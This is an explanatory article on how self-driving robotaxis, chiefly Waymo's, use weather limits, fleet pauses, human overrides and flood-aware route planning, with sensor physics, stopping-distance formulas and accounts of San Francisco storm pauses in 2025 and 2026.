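# Manual overrides and programmed exceptions for self-driving cars in bad weather and emergencies

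## How a self-driving car chooses its route, and why people still need to intervene

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, does all the driving while it is switched on. Many people know these cars as robotaxis, driverless taxis that passengers hail by phone. Waymo, the leading American operator, had about 3,000 of them in February 2026 and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, Not Control* (2026). In bad weather or an emergency, the car's normal instructions can keep it on a flooded road or make it stop where a fire engine has to pass. To address this, companies and governments can write an exception, a rule set before the trip that changes what the system may do under stated conditions. They can also give somebody an override, a human command that replaces the system's own decision during the trip.

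### Three decisions in one trip

Every car trip involves three decisions: whether to make it, which roads to take, and how to steer and brake along them. A human driver makes all three, but in a robotaxi different parties make them, and the law treats them differently. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules adopted in April 2026, defines the driving task as the real-time work of operating a vehicle: steering, accelerating, braking, watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes "strategic" functions such as trip scheduling and the choice of destinations and waypoints, so a car can perform the driving task perfectly on a trip that should not have been started.

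Suppose a rider in the San Francisco Bay Area wants to go to Berryessa Station, a rail stop in the larger service area that Waymo announced in late October 2026. She chooses the trip by entering the station in the app, and Waymo agrees to it by accepting a destination inside the area it serves. California's rules class her as a passenger, who may summon the car and enter a destination but has no part in operating it.

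Waymo explains on its help page for riders that the car plans its route before the trip starts, using maps of road profiles, traffic lights and other fixed features. The app shows the route to the passenger in green and the route from there to the destination in blue. Speed is one factor in the choice. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025) reported that when Waymo opened freeway rides to selected passengers in November 2025, the cars used a freeway where that was "meaningfully faster". A car may reroute during the trip to avoid a busy intersection, or because traffic kept it out of a turning lane. The fare stays the same, since Waymo bases it on the most direct route.

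The software steers and brakes continuously while scanning for blockages and predicting what nearby cars and pedestrians will do. If a construction crew has set out cones in an odd pattern, the software may not be able to tell which lane they close. According to Waymo (2024), the system then sends a question to a remote employee, who looks at live camera feeds and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. The employee can also request a particular lane. The system uses the answer to plan its path and keeps driving. The staff who provide this remote assistance never steer the car, according to Waymo's account in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

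The order of the decisions matters because a mistake in an early one affects the later ones. A car that reaches the edge of a flooded dip has already chosen the wrong road, and can avoid the water only by braking.

### Who must act when the system cannot continue

Every robotaxi has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the manufacturer designed its system. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to state these limits and certify that its cars cannot run in autonomous mode outside them. The manufacturer must also describe how a car will react if conditions move outside the limits during a trip, for example if fog settles.

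The levels of automation are useful mainly because they determine who has to bring the trip to a safe end. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines six levels, from 0 to 5, by the roles that designers intend for the person and the system. Up to level 2, a person drives with help from the system. At level 3, the system drives but may issue a takeover request, a signal that the person in the driver's seat must start driving. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the industry association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives a snowstorm as an example of when this might happen. At level 4, which a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat has to meet, the system must cope on its own within its operating limits, while a level 5 system has no such limits.

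What a level 4 system must reach is a safe stop, a stopped, lower-risk state for a trip that cannot or should not continue. Standards call it the minimal risk condition. (Papers for the new UN rules on automated driving use "mitigated risk condition", as a listing in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) shows.)

It is less clear whether a car that halts in a live traffic lane has made a safe stop. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes that the answer should depend on what prevented a better stop. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no driver, human or automated, could reach the shoulder, and the best available result is to stop in the lane, turn on the flashers and call for help. If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the car could still roll to the shoulder, but the system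 can no longer detect whether the way is clear. The essay counts this as a failure of the system, even though stopping in the lane may be the best remaining option.

Level 4 depends on distinguishing a safe stop from any other stop. If any stop counted, every system that reliably stopped somewhere would qualify, including level 3 features that stop in their lane when the driver does not respond. California's deployment rules are broadly in line with the essay and call for a stop a safe distance from the active lanes "to the extent practicable".

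Even the stricter reading misses some harms, because California defines a safe stop by the risk of a crash, and a stationary car can also do harm by being in the way. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026).

### Exceptions and overrides

A programmed exception and a manual override can produce the same manoeuvre. A car might cross a solid line to get round a fallen tree because an exception permits this when the lane is blocked, or because a remote employee has told it to. Programmers have time to test an exception, but they must guess at the situations in which it will apply. The remote employee can see the actual tree, at least through a camera, but has much less time to decide.

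Once a company has loaded a programmed exception, it applies in every car at no further cost, even if it is wrong. Manual overrides are limited by the number of people available to make them. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for its 3,000 cars.

California's deployment rules require a manufacturer to certify that its system obeys traffic law "except when necessary" to make the car's occupants or other road users safer. This exception is very general, and the manufacturer has to decide how to define "necessary" in software.

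Some measures fall between manual overrides and programmed exceptions. With an emergency geofencing message, an official tells a company to keep its cars out of a named area for a set time. The message starts as a human command and then works like a temporary rule in each car. The answer about the cones is also a border case. Waymo told a US senator that its system can reject suggestions from remote staff, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. When the system can reject a suggestion, the employee is giving advice and the decision stays in the car. Remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes directly from a distance, is clearly an override. TechYes (2026) reported that Tesla has acknowledged its staff occasionally do this at up to 10 mph.

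### Why automatic route choice is not enough

A route planner uses a stored map and whatever the sensors can detect now. Neither shows a road change that is beyond the sensors' range and more recent than the last map update. California requires manufacturers to keep updating their maps as the physical surroundings change. The software also has to respond correctly to the hazards it detects. In April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio slowed for a flooded road and then drove into it, and the company decided on a recall four days later, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Closed freeway lanes were among the reasons for another Waymo recall in November 2026, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Better sensors and faster map updates would reduce this problem but probably not eliminate it.

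They would do little about a second gap, the system's lack of information about the purpose of the trip. A man going to hospital to visit his sister and a man going there with chest pain enter the same address, so the planner has no basis for treating them differently. The standard fallback of stopping on a wide shoulder would inconvenience the visitor, but for the man with chest pain it would lower the risk of a crash while raising the risk that he dies. The Stanford essay's list of places that might count as a safe stop under the right circumstances reflects this, ranging from an active traffic lane to the front of a hospital emergency department. Choosing among them requires information about the passenger that somebody has to supply.

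Police and other emergency personnel can also overrule the car, its passenger and its owner. When an officer closes a street, the order holds even if the street looks clear. In late 2026, two police cars were weaving across a California freeway to slow traffic because workers were standing on the road ahead. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes how a Waymo tried to pass them on the left until the officers moved over and blocked it. The car's sensors may well have registered a free lane, but the police had closed it. Since July 2026, California's Vehicle Code, as published by FindLaw, has let police, firefighters and emergency dispatchers enforce such decisions on cars with nobody at the wheel by having a car immobilised or moved, or by sending geofencing messages.

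Regulators have the same power, but theirs works more slowly. The April 2026 rules let the DMV limit a company's territory, road types, hours, weather conditions or fleet size. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the company's permit. Hogan reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, and that the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide. That month, a passenger going to Berryessa could no longer get a freeway route, even though the map and the traffic had not changed.

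### The case against letting people intervene

In 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, ran a full-page advertisement with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers." Yoshida traces the same attitude through the rest of the industry in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* If the headline is right, an override gives tired, hurried or badly informed people another chance to cause the crashes that automation had removed.

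Substantial evidence supports this view. Waymo reported in September 2026 that, over more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than the benchmark for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Some evidence also suggests that cars can follow bad instructions from remote staff. All seven companies that answered Senator Ed Markey's inquiry into their remote staff claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) replied that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on the claim.

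Waymo's figures come from the company itself, and they reflect the combined performance of its cars and the remote staff the cars can call on. None of the seven companies disclosed how often such staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The safety researcher Phil Koopman therefore argues that a robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged together, a point he makes about Waymo in particular in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026). Crash counts also mostly measure the third decision, steering and braking, so they leave out failures such as a robotaxi blocking the exit of a fire station without hitting anything.

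Koopman's other reply, which Yoshida quotes, is that human drivers make mistakes independently, while identical software tends to fail in the same way everywhere at once. If 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars handle a dead traffic light correctly, 20 cars still mishandle it at the same moment, perhaps during an earthquake.

The objection that intervention lets human error back in is strongest when people take over the steering, because the software has a good record there. It is weaker when they close a road or cancel a trip, since they often have information or authority that the software lacks. It also applies to programmed exceptions, because a programmer's mistake is a human error copied to every car. The test for each mechanism below is whether it prevents more harm than it causes by letting human error back in.

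The sooner any of these people can act, the more harm they can prevent. The legal time limits in the table come from California law.

| Who | How fast | With what power |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Days: four passed between the San Antonio flood and Waymo's decision on a recall | Changes the rules for every car in the fleet, without seeing the individual scene |
| Fleet operator | Two minutes to instruct the fleet after an emergency geofencing message | Closes areas or road types to its cars, or suspends the service |
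| Person in the car | A level 3 driver: as soon as he or she responds to the takeover request. A robotaxi passenger: as soon as remote staff answer | The driver takes full control. The passenger can enter a destination and speak to staff, but cannot drive |
| Remote employee | A signal delay of about 0.15 to 0.25 seconds each way at Waymo, per Particle News, plus the time the person needs to look and decide | Mostly advice; at some companies, remote driving at low speed |
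| Official | Police and fire crews: 30 seconds to reach a remote employee. Regulators: usually after an incident | Police and fire crews can have a car stopped or moved and an area closed. Regulators can cut roads, hours, weather and fleet size |

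## Weather limits: when the car must slow down, stop or stay parked

Bad weather shortens the distance at which a self-driving car's sensors can detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. The car is safe only while it can stop within the distance its sensors cover, so it has to slow down as the two distances get closer and leave the road when no practical speed is slow enough. Companies handle most of this with exceptions programmed in advance, because a storm hits hundreds of cars at once and remote staff cannot attend to each one, but pausing a whole fleet is an override by the operator.

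### What rain, fog, snow and spray do to the sensors

Lidar, which most robotaxis use to measure distance, sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a 3D cloud of points. Fog weakens each pulse on the way out and again on the way back. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset of driving in fog, models the loss with the Beer–Lambert law: the power that returns is proportional to exp(−2αR), where R is the distance to the object, α is the density of the fog and the 2 accounts for the round trip. The dataset defines visibility as the range at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air, which makes α about 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with 50 m of visibility, a car 25 m away therefore returns about 5% of the light it would return in clear air, and a car 50 m away about 0.25%. (This assumes that fog dims the laser as much as it dims visible light.)

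Fog also reflects part of the pulse straight back. Typical lidars keep only the two or three strongest reflections along each ray, so they can lose the reflection from a car behind thick fog. To measure how often this happens, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 m from a lidar, blew artificial fog into the gap, and recorded the full signal before the sensor discarded anything. In the hardest condition, where fog cut the vehicles' reflections to less than 40% of their normal strength, the object was among the three strongest reflections for only 34.9% of the rays. This figure doesn't show how often a robotaxi would miss a car, because a detector can sometimes recognise one from a third of its points. But the distances were very short. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 20 m in about 1.4 seconds. The weak reflections are still in the raw signal,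 and better processing may recover some of them.

Rain degrades lidar readings less than thick fog does. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) put a lidar, a radar and a camera side by side in an indoor test hall and drove a car towards them from 20 m away. The lidar registered about 14,000 points on the ground in dry air. It registered about 8,000 in rain, partly because puddles deflected the beams, and about 2,000 in fog with 8 m of visibility. The camera's software detected the car with low confidence in fog until it came close, and often missed it altogether in the dark.

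The radar detected the car in every condition, although in heavy rain it also detected raindrops up to 11 m away. Car radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog hardly affects it. *FogDrive* and *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) therefore leave their radar data unchanged when they simulate fog. Measurements support that choice, but good radar results on these datasets still partly reflect the assumption that fog has no effect. Radar also gives a much coarser picture than lidar or a camera, so it may show that something is ahead without showing what it is.

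A useful measure for cameras is how far away the software can reliably detect an object. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured this on a road in Virginia where towers produce artificial rain. At night in the rain, the best of five detection models could reliably detect a red sedan out to an average of about 37 m, and the worst out to about 4 m. These were general-purpose models that had not been retrained, so a robotaxi's own software would probably do better.

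Spray from other vehicles makes it even harder for cameras and lidar to detect what is ahead. *SemanticSpray++* (2024) contains recordings from a car following another at 20 to 30 m on a wet surface, at 50 to 130 km/h. In its camera images, wipers block the view, spray blurs it, and sunlight reflected off the wet road hides the vehicle ahead. *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) found that artificial water mist removed 57 to 63% of the lidar points on the front of a car. Tyre spray has different droplets and keeps moving, so the figure is only a rough guide to the effect on a road. Spray depends on speed and traffic as well as rainfall, and a weather station cannot measure it.

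The findings on snow are harder to interpret. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, ran five detection models on lidar recordings from winter roads in Michigan and Canada. Falling snow made up as much as 28% of the points, yet the models detected cars better as the snow got heavier. The snowflakes did interfere with detection, at least in Michigan, where filtering them out raised scores by an average of 6.7%. But the cars in the heavy-snow recordings also had more lidar points on them, which more than made up for the interference. Yang and Bos suspect that settled snow makes a car bigger and less shiny, so that it reflects more light back to the sensor, but they have not yet tested this. Until somebody does, a company would be unwise to base a snow limit on how detection scores change with snowfall.

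### Grip and stopping distance

Engineers describe grip by the friction coefficient μ, the ratio of the largest braking force to the weight of the car. A car travelling at speed v covers a distance vt during the reaction time t, before the brakes act. The brakes then have to remove its kinetic energy, ½mv², with a force of μmg, where m is the car's mass and g is gravity (9.81 m/s²). That takes a distance of v²/(2μg), and the mass cancels out. The total is

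d = vt + v²/(2μg)

The results below are for a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) with a reaction time of one second. The friction values are illustrative, since real ones vary with tyres, road surface, water depth and speed.

| Friction μ | Typical of | Reaction | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Dry asphalt | 28 m | 56 m | 84 m |
| 0.4 | Wet road | 28 m | 98 m | 126 m |
| 0.1 | Ice | 28 m | 393 m | 421 m |

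Even if a computer reacts faster than a person, the car needs almost as much distance to stop on ice. Cutting the reaction time to half a second shortens the 421 m stopping distance by only 14 m.

A car in fog has the opposite problem, because it knows roughly how far it can see and needs a speed to match. Solving the equation for v gives

v = μg(√(t² + 2d/(μg)) − t)

With 60 m of visibility and μ = 0.4, the top speed is 18.1 m/s, or about 65 km/h. At the same visibility on an icy road, with μ = 0.1, it drops to about 36 km/h. The formula should use the distance at which the car's software detects things, which may be shorter than the visibility in a weather report. Jiang and colleagues' best model reached a detection distance of 37 m on a rainy night, which would allow about 49 km/h at μ = 0.4.

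Even these speeds are upper limits, because the formula assumes a flat road, full braking and a stationary obstacle. An oncoming car would use up part of the available distance. Slowing down also creates a risk of being hit from behind. If human drivers on a foggy freeway are still doing 100 km/h, a robotaxi at 65 km/h could cause a collision and would be safer on another road or parked.

Grip is harder to monitor than visibility. The car's sensors detect fog as soon as the car enters it, but wheel slip only indicates the friction of the road already under the tyres. The car has to estimate the grip ahead from the temperature, the look of the surface, or reports from other cars that have just been there. A cautious rule would therefore assume ice whenever the surface is wet and the temperature is near freezing, even though on many of those nights there would be no ice.

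### How weather becomes an operating limit

The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out how to describe the operating limits of an automated driving system. It classifies temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall as weather, gives lighting, connectivity and particulates such as fog their own headings, and includes the road surface in the description of the road. It calls for objective limits and a fallback manoeuvre when conditions go outside them. "Heavy rain" would not be an objective limit, because two people could disagree about whether the rain on a given evening qualified.

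ISO 34503 leaves each developer to write the definition for its own system. It does not cover how a car should monitor the conditions it lists, so a company could describe a friction limit perfectly without any way to detect when the road's friction falls below it. The standard also acknowledges that no definition will cover everything a car may meet.

Software can check a weather limit only if it is written in a fixed format. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) turns the ISO classification, which measures rain in millimetres per hour, into code that can test whether a scenario is within the limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) breaks each limit into a class, an attribute, a unit and a constraint. For example, a limit could have the class "rain", the attribute "rate", the unit "mm/h"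 and the constraint "below 10".

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives a fuller example, listing the limits of an experimental path planner for German motorways. The air temperature must be between −20 and 50 °C, the wind below force 8 (about 74 km/h), the friction coefficient between 0.15 and 1.2, and the speed at most 130 km/h. Each range is reasonable alone, but together they allow a car to travel at 130 km/h with a friction coefficient of 0.15, when it would need about 480 m to stop by the formula above. Weather limits therefore have to be conditional, with a maximum speed for each level of friction and visibility, and the ISO format allows conditional statements.

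*Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026), an aviation paper, gives three levels of severity for each kind of weather. The levels for rain are 2.5, 7.6 and 50 mm/h, but for advanced air mobility, which includes air taxis, they are 1, 2.5 and 7.6 mm/h. Rain of 7.6 mm/h is therefore at the middle level for one class of aircraft and the top level for another. The paper also tells operators to look for places where several measures cross their limits together, such as strong wind with poor visibility. A robotaxi company could use the same scheme, with a lower top speed at the first level, a ban on fast roads at the second and a pause at the third.

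Rain limits have to be based on tests, but the rainfall in a test can differ from the nominal setting. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* that when operators of one German facility set its sprinklers to 50 mm/h, instruments measured an average of about 31 mm/h. A company that relied on the setting would approve its cars for 50 mm/h after testing them at about 31. Earlier lidar studies that Xia and colleagues review also disagree about how rain affects the number of points detected on a target. In one study the number fell steadily as the rain increased, in another it fell and then partly recovered, and in a third it hardly changed. Differences in drop size and the spread of the spray may explain some of the disagreement, which suggests that rain rate alone is a crude basis for a limit.

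### From a weather reading to a decision

Once a company has set its weather limits, software or a person checks weather information against them throughout the day, both in the cars and at the control centre. Depending on the result, the cars drive normally, slow down or stop safely, or the company pauses the fleet.

The fastest information comes from the car itself. Sezgin and colleagues built a monitor that rates radar, lidar and camera separately as good, moderate or poor. It uses signs such as the sharpness of the image or the density of the lidar points, and it rates the lidar and radar for every 2 m of distance, because a sensor may work well at 6 m and badly at 16 m. *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021) estimated the rain rate from a car's own lidar and tested the method in a Japanese rain simulator that can produce up to 300 mm/h. For choosing a speed,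 a rating of the sensors is more useful than a rain rate, because it also reflects spray, dirt and ice on the sensor's cover.

Onboard sensors cover only the next few seconds of driving. Forecasts reach hours or days ahead but are less certain and apply to whole districts. Official alerts, such as a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service, combine a forecast with a judgement about how serious the weather will be. They also give a company a reason for its decision that riders and city officials will understand.

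Slowing down suits brief conditions, such as a shower or a thin bank of fog, and the car can do it alone. A safe stop is for conditions that have already exceeded the car's limits, but it becomes less safe as more cars do it. If 50 robotaxis with the same threshold enter the same fog bank, all 50 will look for somewhere to stop within minutes of each other, probably on the same few roads.

A fleet pause avoids this if it starts early enough. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes one during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. The company directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion or blocking emergency vehicles. This takes time and requires passable streets. If a company waits until its cars detect deep water, the way back to the depot may be flooded too, so the decision to pause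 has to rely mainly on forecasts and alerts.

### How likely a hazard must be before the fleet pauses

A forecast gives a probability, and a company has to decide what probability justifies a pause. Call the chance of a real hazard p. If the company pauses and no hazard comes, it has caused a needless pause at a cost of C_false. If it keeps driving and the hazard is real, it pays C_miss, the extra harm compared with having paused. The expected cost of pausing is (1 − p) × C_false and the expected cost of driving on is p × C_miss. Pausing is the better choice when the second is larger than the first, which happens when

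p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If failing to pause when necessary is 50 times as harmful as pausing needlessly, the probability threshold for pausing is 1/51, or about 2%. The threshold would be about 9% at a ratio of 10 and about 0.5% at a ratio of 200.

If a company pauses service every time the chance of a hazard just reaches 2%, about 49 of every 50 pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary. Riders and reporters will see false alarms, although the policy is working as intended. The company will be under pressure to raise the threshold, and years may pass before a storm that justifies keeping it at 2%.

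The rule has two weak points. First, forecasters would have to tell a 1% chance of impassable streets from a 3% chance, and they have few past cases of such rare events to check their forecasts against. Second, the threshold depends on which harms the company counts. It will naturally count lost fares and damage to its reputation, but it may leave out the harm to a patient whose ambulance waits behind a stalled robotaxi, which would set the threshold too high, or to a night nurse who cannot get home, which would set it too low.

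### Why resuming needs a stricter threshold

If a company pauses service when visibility falls below 60 m and resumes as soon as it rises above 60 m, drifting fog could make it switch between the two ten times in an hour, repeatedly sending cars out to collect riders and then stranding them. Resuming only after visibility has stayed above 100 m for half an hour prevents this. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to stop the heating from switching on and off every minute.

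The cost formula leads to the same conclusion. Part of the cost of a needless pause comes from cancelled rides, passengers who have to get out early, and cars driving back empty. If these make up half the cost, a company that has already paused has already incurred that half, and staying parked needlessly adds only the other half. The threshold for resuming is then 0.5/(0.5 + 50), or about 1%. So the company should pause when the chance of a hazard rises above 2% and resume when it falls below 1%.

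Water can stand in a dip for hours after the rain has stopped, and a road can stay icy after the air has warmed up. Because weather readings can miss these hazards, a company should confirm that the streets are clear before it resumes service, for example with reports from the city or by sending out a few empty cars.

### Three weather pauses in San Francisco

Waymo paused its San Francisco Bay Area service because of weather on 25 December 2025 and on 18 and 23 November 2026. It acted on a different kind of information each time.

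Waymo paused its San Francisco service on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash flood warning from early that morning. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported that the company cited the warning's "critical severity" and told customers in the app that it was the reason for the pause. The weather service uses a warning for flooding that is happening or about to happen, and a watch when flooding is possible. Waymo evidently did not wait for every alert to end, since it resumed service while a flash flood watch was in force until 10 p.m. the next day. The decision is defensible because waiting would have kept the cars off the road for another day of the holiday when flooding was only possible, but it left a smaller safety margin if a second wave of rain came.

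Waymo paused its robotaxi service on 18 November 2026, when some cars were already in trouble. Downtown San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain that day, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly as much as in an average November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had watched the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not stop the service until around 11 a.m., after people had posted videos of a robotaxi standing in a flooded crosswalk. The mayor counted at least five cars stuck on flooded streets. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes two that blocked traffic, one beside the Panhandle park and the other on Bayshore Boulevard near the freeway.

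The smaller fleet probably limited the damage, since fewer cars could get stuck. But Waymo evidently took the forecast seriously enough to act on it, and still kept carrying passengers into the heaviest rain, six months after recalling its fleet over flooded roads. If failing to pause when necessary is really many times worse than pausing needlessly, the forecast of a record storm should have been enough to stop the service before the morning.

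Waymo's condition for returning was stricter than the one it had apparently used at Christmas. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) quotes an app message in which Waymo promised to return "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear". Both conditions had to be met, but Waymo gave no number that anyone outside the company could check. Service resumed the next morning.

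Five days after the storm, Waymo paused service ahead of more bad weather. On Sunday 22 November, after several days of talks with the city, it announced that service would stop at 4 a.m. on Monday. According to WOKV's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the company cited forecasts of a severe atmospheric river (a long band of very moist air), "historic King Tides" and official safety advisories. King tides are the highest tides of the year and can flood low streets near the shore even on a dry day, so a limit based only on rain rate would not have covered that risk.

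World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務* reported that by the time the pause began, forecasters expected less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, with the heaviest rain on Tuesday night, when the tide would be low. The pause may therefore have been partly unnecessary, but that would not make it a mistake. At a threshold of 2%, most pauses are unnecessary, and pausing can be judged fairly only by comparing many pauses with many storms. Still, the precaution meant a long interruption, because the service stopped well over a day before the expected peak and Waymo planned to restore it gradually over several days.

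### What riders do instead

A pause in service mostly inconveniences riders, including some who are already in a car. On 18 November, Amy Gutiérrez's robotaxi stopped at a flooded intersection while other drivers honked around it. Infobae reports that half an hour passed before Waymo's staff remotely moved the car into the right-hand lane. Another rider received an instruction from the car to stay inside while it stood in the road. An earlier pause would have spared both riders the wait, but they would have had to find another way to travel.

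Riders who have not yet set off can stay at home, take a bus or find a car with a human driver. The last option matters most for safety, because the pause then moves the risk to another car without removing it. If 60% of a robotaxi company's riders switched to human-driven cars, a pause would reduce the number of crashes only if the robotaxis' crash risk in that storm was more than 60% of the human drivers' risk. (This leaves out other harms, such as a blocked ambulance.)

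Waymo would probably pass that test in ordinary weather. CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* reported an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finding that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. But none of those cities has much snow or ice, and if a company parks its cars in the worst weather, its crash record doesn't cover those conditions. So the 68% figure doesn't show whether a robotaxi in a flood or a blizzard is safer than the human driver who would replace it.

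A pause can disrupt riders less when officials have already advised against travel. Before the November storms, the city had asked residents to avoid nonessential travel, and a rider who cancels a shopping trip loses little. But the remaining trips are the important ones, and the people making them may have few alternatives at 5 a.m. The mayor had also urged people to use Monday for errands and holiday travel, before the weather got worse, but Waymo's pause began that day. A pause from Monday night would have covered the forecast peak and left riders the day the city had recommended. But it would have given Waymo less time to bring its cars in, and tides were already a concern.

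### Driverless service in snow

Snow is the most difficult condition for weather limits because it reduces grip, clutters sensor data and can last for days. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025), Waymo claimed that its system could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and described snowier winter weather as the next step. Ikeda and colleagues note that commercial robotaxi services are still concentrated in warm cities with clear weather.

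Denver is Waymo's first big step away from that pattern. Waymo tested cars there with people in the driver's seat during the winter of 2025–26, but the season was warm and dry. The company told Denver7 that this did not matter much, because the entire fleet benefits from what one car learns elsewhere, including in Minneapolis's routine snowstorms (*Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, 2026). Every car can run the same software, but it is less clear that experience of one city's snow prepares a car for another city's hills, ploughing and refreezing slush.

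Waymo opened its Denver service to the public in September 2026, in an area of about 60 square miles. The cars are a newer model, the Ojai, with a system that cleans snow and ice off the sensors, according to KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026). Waymo trained them in California's Sierra mountains and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Cleaning the sensors doesn't improve the tires' grip, however. At a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.1, a car needs about 49 m to stop even from 32 km/h, and more on a downhill slope.

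In late November 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* reported that Waymo was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions. The company already had a public driverless service in Denver but had not yet run it through a winter. KUNC asked Scott Moura, a professor at Berkeley, whether the cars would be safer than human drivers in Denver's bad weather, and he answered, "We'll see." The answer will depend partly on how often Waymo pauses service. If it parks the fleet every time snow settles, its Denver crash figures will look good in spring but will include almost no driving on snow.

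## Choosing roads when some may be flooded or closed

Pausing the fleet stops service everywhere, even though a storm may flood only a few underpasses and creek crossings. If the routing software can keep cars away from those places, the company can keep serving the rest of the city. But the software has to choose routes before anyone can be sure which roads are flooded.

### Route planning as a search for the cheapest path

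A route planner stores the road network as a graph, in which junctions are points and the stretches of road between them are links. Each link has a weight, usually its expected travel time, and a route's total is the sum of its links' weights. Dijkstra's algorithm, published in 1959 and still the textbook method, finds the route with the lowest total by working outwards from the start. At each step it takes the junction with the lowest total so far among those not yet fixed, fixes that total, and checks whether going through this junction gives its neighbours a lower total. Once it has fixed the destination's total, no route with a lower total can exist, as long as no link has a negative weight.

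A programmer can add an exception to this search in two ways. One is a hard ban, which deletes a link from the graph, so that the search can never return a route that uses it, however long the detour. The other is a penalty, which raises the link's cost and leaves it available if everything else is worse. A ban suits a street that the police have closed. A penalty suits a road that might flood, and its size can come from the same weighing of chance against harm that sets the threshold for a fleet pause. If a route takes t minutes, has a chance p of being flooded, and meeting a flood counts as L minutes of harm, then

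cost = t + p × L

Suppose a flood counts as 300 minutes, and the car can take either a short route through an underpass or a longer one over a hill.

| Route | Travel time | Flood chance | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (underpass) | 12 min | 3% | 9 min | 21 min |
| B (hill) | 17 min | 0.1% | 0.3 min | 17.3 min |

The planner picks B, although it is five minutes slower. It switches back to A when the chance of flooding, p, falls below about 1.8%, because 12 + 300p is then less than 17.3.

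The 300 minutes is a judgement, but B remains the better choice for any value above about 172 minutes. The figure should arguably depend on whether anyone is in the car. A flood that ruins an empty robotaxi costs money and may block a street, but the same flood could drown a passenger, so a company could reasonably let empty cars use roads that it forbids to occupied ones.

The flood chance is the less reliable number. Suppose route A's 3% comes from three dips with a 1% chance each. If they flood independently, the chance of meeting at least one flood is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. But one cloudburst may well fill all three or none, in which case the route's chance is only 1%, its cost is 15 minutes, and A beats B. Dijkstra's algorithm adds up costs link by link and cannot represent dips that flood together. Here the error makes the planner too cautious, which is better than making it not cautious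 enough.

### Why a penalty can still send a car into water

Because the penalty is finite, a long enough detour will always outweigh it. If a fallen tree closes route B and the next alternative takes 50 minutes, the search returns route A even when A's flood chance is 12%, because A's 12-minute drive and 36-minute penalty add up to only 48 minutes. Few people would knowingly put a passenger in a car with a 12% chance of meeting a flood to save 38 minutes.

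The penalty also treats each trip separately. A 1.5% chance may be acceptable for one car, but if 100 cars take route A in the same hour, probably either none of them will meet water or many will.

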